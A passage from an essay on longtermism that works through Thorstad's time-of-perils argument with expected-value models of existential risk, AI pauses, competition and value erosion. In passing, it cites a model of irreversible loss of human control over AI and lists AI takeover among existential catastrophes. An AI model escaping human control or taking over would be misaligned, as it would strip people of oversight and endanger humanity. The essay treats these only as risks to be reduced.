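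The largest gap in this discussion concerns AI. In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the argument that AI could end the time of perils by putting civilization under a single entity able to manage existential risks. Thorstad says that judging this argument would require settling questions about AI that are too difficult for one paper. So the paper does not refute the view that AI will end the competition.

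*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, treats the arrival of superintelligent AI as a danger that humanity faces once, and suggests that a benign singleton might then neutralise the other risks. But it grants that some risk might persist unless benign AI gains a permanent advantage over all its competitors. The post puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5 or 10 percent. When a reader asked why it was not 0.5 or 50 percent, the author answered that the figure was a subjective judgment.

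### Ending the danger

Thorstad's low values apply to actions that help humanity survive one century. The same calculation gives much higher values for actions that might end the danger.

Suppose the risk stays at 1 percent per century, so that the future is worth 99*v*. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.1*v*. Another action leaves this century's risk almost unchanged but adds one percentage point to the chance that the risk falls permanently to 0.01 percent. The future would then be worth 9,999*v*, so the extra percentage point is worth 0.01 × (9,999 − 99)*v*, or 99*v*, nearly a thousand times as much as the cut to this century's risk.

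The percentage point would be worth about 100*v* whether the lasting risk were 1 percent or 20 percent, so the value of ending the danger barely depends on how bad it is. It depends much more on how soon the danger ends. If the risk falls only after ten centuries, the percentage point is worth about 90*v* when the risk until then is 1 percent per century, but only about 11*v* when it is 20 percent.

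There are still reasons to try to make this century safer. Adding a percentage point to the chance of permanent safety might be thousands of times harder than cutting one century's risk by a tenth, and people can end the competition in the next century only if they survive this one. Temporary measures can also lead to permanent ones. In the simple model, an agreement that removed all risk for two centuries and then lapsed would be worth 2*v*. If the agreement also had a 1 in 5,000 chance of growing into a settlement that kept the risk at 0.01 percent for good, that chance would add about another 2*v*. Someone who expects competition to last therefore has reason to ask what a pause in AI development would make possible later, for instance whether rivals would learn to inspect one another's data centres.

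A pause can also have lasting effects through research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models the irreversible loss of human control over AI and separates the state risk of having capable models in the world from the step risk of training stronger ones. A pause removes only the step risk, and only while it lasts, but researchers can use the time to learn things that make every later model safer. In Thorstad's model, a measure that cuts the risk by a fraction *f* in all centuries is worth *f*/(1 − *f*) × *v*/*r*. For a cut of a tenth, that is about 11*v* when the risk is 1 percent, but only about 0.56*v* when it is 20 percent. Permanent knowledge therefore helps much less if the danger stays high despite it, as it might if the least careful developers ignored what the others had learned. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger.

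Safety must also be uninterrupted. Suppose a world government keeps the risk at 0.01 percent per century, but it breaks up once every ten centuries, and the rivalry that follows raises the risk to 10 percent for a century. The future is then worth about 98*v*, compared with 9,999*v* if the government never broke up. That is slightly less than the future would be worth under a steady risk of 1 percent per century, even though the risk is only 0.01 percent in nine centuries out of ten.

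Expecting the danger to last may also make people less willing to prevent it. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) note that parents who may die before enjoying their savings can still expect their children to enjoy them, but extinction would leave no descendants. A family of constant size with no other reason to be impatient therefore discounts the future at a rate equal to the extinction risk. If that risk is 0.1 percent a year, a benefit a century away counts for about 90 percent as much as the same benefit today, but only about 37 percent as much if the risk is 1 percent. Growiec and Prettner conclude that a greater threat of extinction weakens the incentive to invest in avoiding it.

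The model treats the risk as constant, so it best describes people who expect competition to continue whatever they do. People who believed that one treaty could end the danger would still have a strong incentive to pay for that treaty.

### A small chance of lasting safety

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, concluded that the time of perils hypothesis is probably false. In *Rule high stakes in, not out*, the philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell objects that Thorstad's argument requires the hypothesis to have a negligible probability, because even a 1 percent chance that the stakes are extremely high makes them high in expectation.

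For example, someone might be nearly certain that a risk of 20 percent per century will last for ever, but give some credence to a danger that ends after two centuries. The table shows what cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth to them:

| Credence that the danger is short | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% | Later risk of 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.26*v* | 1.7*v* | 160*v* |
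| 1 in 10,000 | 0.10*v* | 0.12*v* | 1.7*v* |
| 1 in a million | 0.10*v* | 0.10*v* | 0.12*v* |

If the danger were certain to last, the cut in risk would be worth 0.1*v. Even a 1 in 100 chance that the danger will end can make the cut worth 1,600 times as much, but only if the risk after that is tiny.

To get the large values in the table, someone must also give some credence to the risk being high now and low later. Suppose instead that they think the risk is equally likely to be 20 percent or 0.1 percent, and that it will stay the same for ever in either case. On average the future is worth about 500*v* to them, yet cutting this century's risk by a tenth is still worth only 0.1*v*, because it is worth that much at either level of risk.

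Thorstad answers this objection in a blog post, *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025). He argues that anyone can invent a hypothesis with enormous stakes, such as a future dictator who tortures everyone for a very long time, but the stakes are no reason to believe it. The time of perils hypothesis, in the form that produces huge values, combines several strong claims: risk is startlingly high now, it will fall within a few centuries by a factor of perhaps 10,000 or 100,000, and it will then stay low for a million years or more without exception. Thorstad does not think this combination obviously deserves a probability of 1 percent, or even 1 in 100,000, and he wants to see arguments for whatever number people choose.

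Thorstad adds that using this reply repeatedly weakens the case for reducing existential risk. If the case depends on two independent hypotheses that each have a 1 percent chance of being true, the chance that both are true is only 1 in 10,000. Thorstad is writing a book that pursues this strategy of "shedding zeroes", in which several objections together weaken the case more than any one of them could alone.

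Yetter-Chappell replies, in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the post, that the 1 percent figure was an illustration and that the time of perils is far more credible than the dictator Carol. The published paper had called the arguments for the time of perils inconclusive, but that does not make its probability negligible.

Yetter-Chappell is right about the logic, and Thorstad is right that the probability needs support. A credence of at least 1 percent that something will restrain the competition within a few centuries seems reasonable, because states have grown larger over history, rivals have sometimes kept agreements, and new technology might favour defence. The claim that this restraint would hold almost perfectly for a million years has much less support. *Summary: Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, which outlines another of Thorstad's papers, explains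 that small cuts in the total risk over a long future require enormous cuts in the risk per century. If the risk were constant, it would have to be below about 1 in 2 million per century for humanity to have even a 1 percent chance of lasting a billion years.

However, humanity's future could be very valuable even without such a sudden and complete fall in risk. A commenter on *Rule high stakes in, not out* notes that the risk per century only has to fall in inverse proportion to the number of centuries. Suppose it is 20 percent in the first century, half of that in the second, a third in the third and so on. Extinction is certain eventually, but humanity has about a 14 percent chance of lasting a million years. Those million years alone are worth about 1,700*v* in expectation, and cutting the first century's risk from 20 to 18 percent is worth more than 40*v*. People who expect competition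 to continue could therefore still place a high value on surviving this century, if they have reason to think that rivals will keep getting better at managing the competition.

### Surviving into a poor future

The argument so far depends on centuries of survival being worth having. If competition would gradually remove what people value from the future, survival matters less.

In the essay series *Better Futures*, partly written with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) treats the value of the future as the product of two numbers: the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and how good the future would then be, as a share of the best that humanity could feasibly achieve. MacAskill suggests 80 percent for the first and 10 percent for the second, which gives a product of 8 percent. Raising the first number to 100 percent would increase the product to 10 percent, a gain of 2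 percentage points. Raising the second to 100 percent instead would increase it to 80 percent, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large.

These figures compare complete solutions, and nobody has one for either problem. MacAskill thinks it is less clear how to improve the quality of the future than how to prevent catastrophe, so he does not claim that improving it is more important. The 10 percent figure also depends on contested ethical views. Someone who thinks a peaceful, happy world of a hundred billion people would be nearly as good as any possible future would choose a much higher number.

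MacAskill also argues, crediting Philip Trammell, that a world that needs saving from extinction is more likely than others to be badly coordinated. If a lucky intervention stops rivalry between AI developers from killing everyone, the rivalry will still be there and may shape the survivors' future.

Suppose humanity has a 20 percent chance of dying out during the arrival of powerful AI and, if it survives, a 60 percent chance that competition later destroys everything of value. The chance of a good future is 0.8 × 0.4, or 32 percent. Halving the risk of extinction raises it to 36 percent, while halving the risk from competition raises it to 56 percent. But reducing either risk makes reducing the other more valuable. Once the risk from competition has been halved, halving the risk of extinction adds 7 percentage points instead of 4.

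Such a loss of value would be an existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by MacAskill and Assadi, lists permanent totalitarianism, AI takeover, and evolutionary processes that irrevocably erode everything of value. If *r* in Thorstad's formula covers existential catastrophe in this wider sense, it includes value erosion, and reducing the value of the surviving futures for the same reason would count the erosion twice. It also matters which part of *r* an action reduces, since preventing extinction may do nothing about erosion.

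Competition could also make the future worse without ruining it. MacAskill and Assadi argue that people who care about the long term should try to prevent these smaller losses too, because new institutions and divisions of power may soon become permanent. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post about their paper, objects that most such lasting changes might leave the future with less than a tenth of its possible value, and would then count as existential catastrophes. That seems plausible for a future ruled by agents that only want to multiply, but less so for one in which several powers with different values divide up space.

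In one of MacAskill and Assadi's examples, terrorists could use advanced biological weapons to kill everyone, and a strong world government would reduce the chance of extinction this century from 1 percent to zero. But it would also reduce diversity and increase authoritarian control, making the future permanently 5 percent less valuable. Someone who cared only about avoiding existential catastrophe would choose the government, even though it would lower the expected value of the future overall.

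The example assumes the danger lasts one century. If the 1 percent risk instead returned every century and only the government could remove it, humanity's chance of surviving without the government would be about 95.1 percent after five centuries and 94.1 percent after six. Accepting a future that is 5 percent worse would therefore be the better choice if the danger would otherwise last six centuries or more.
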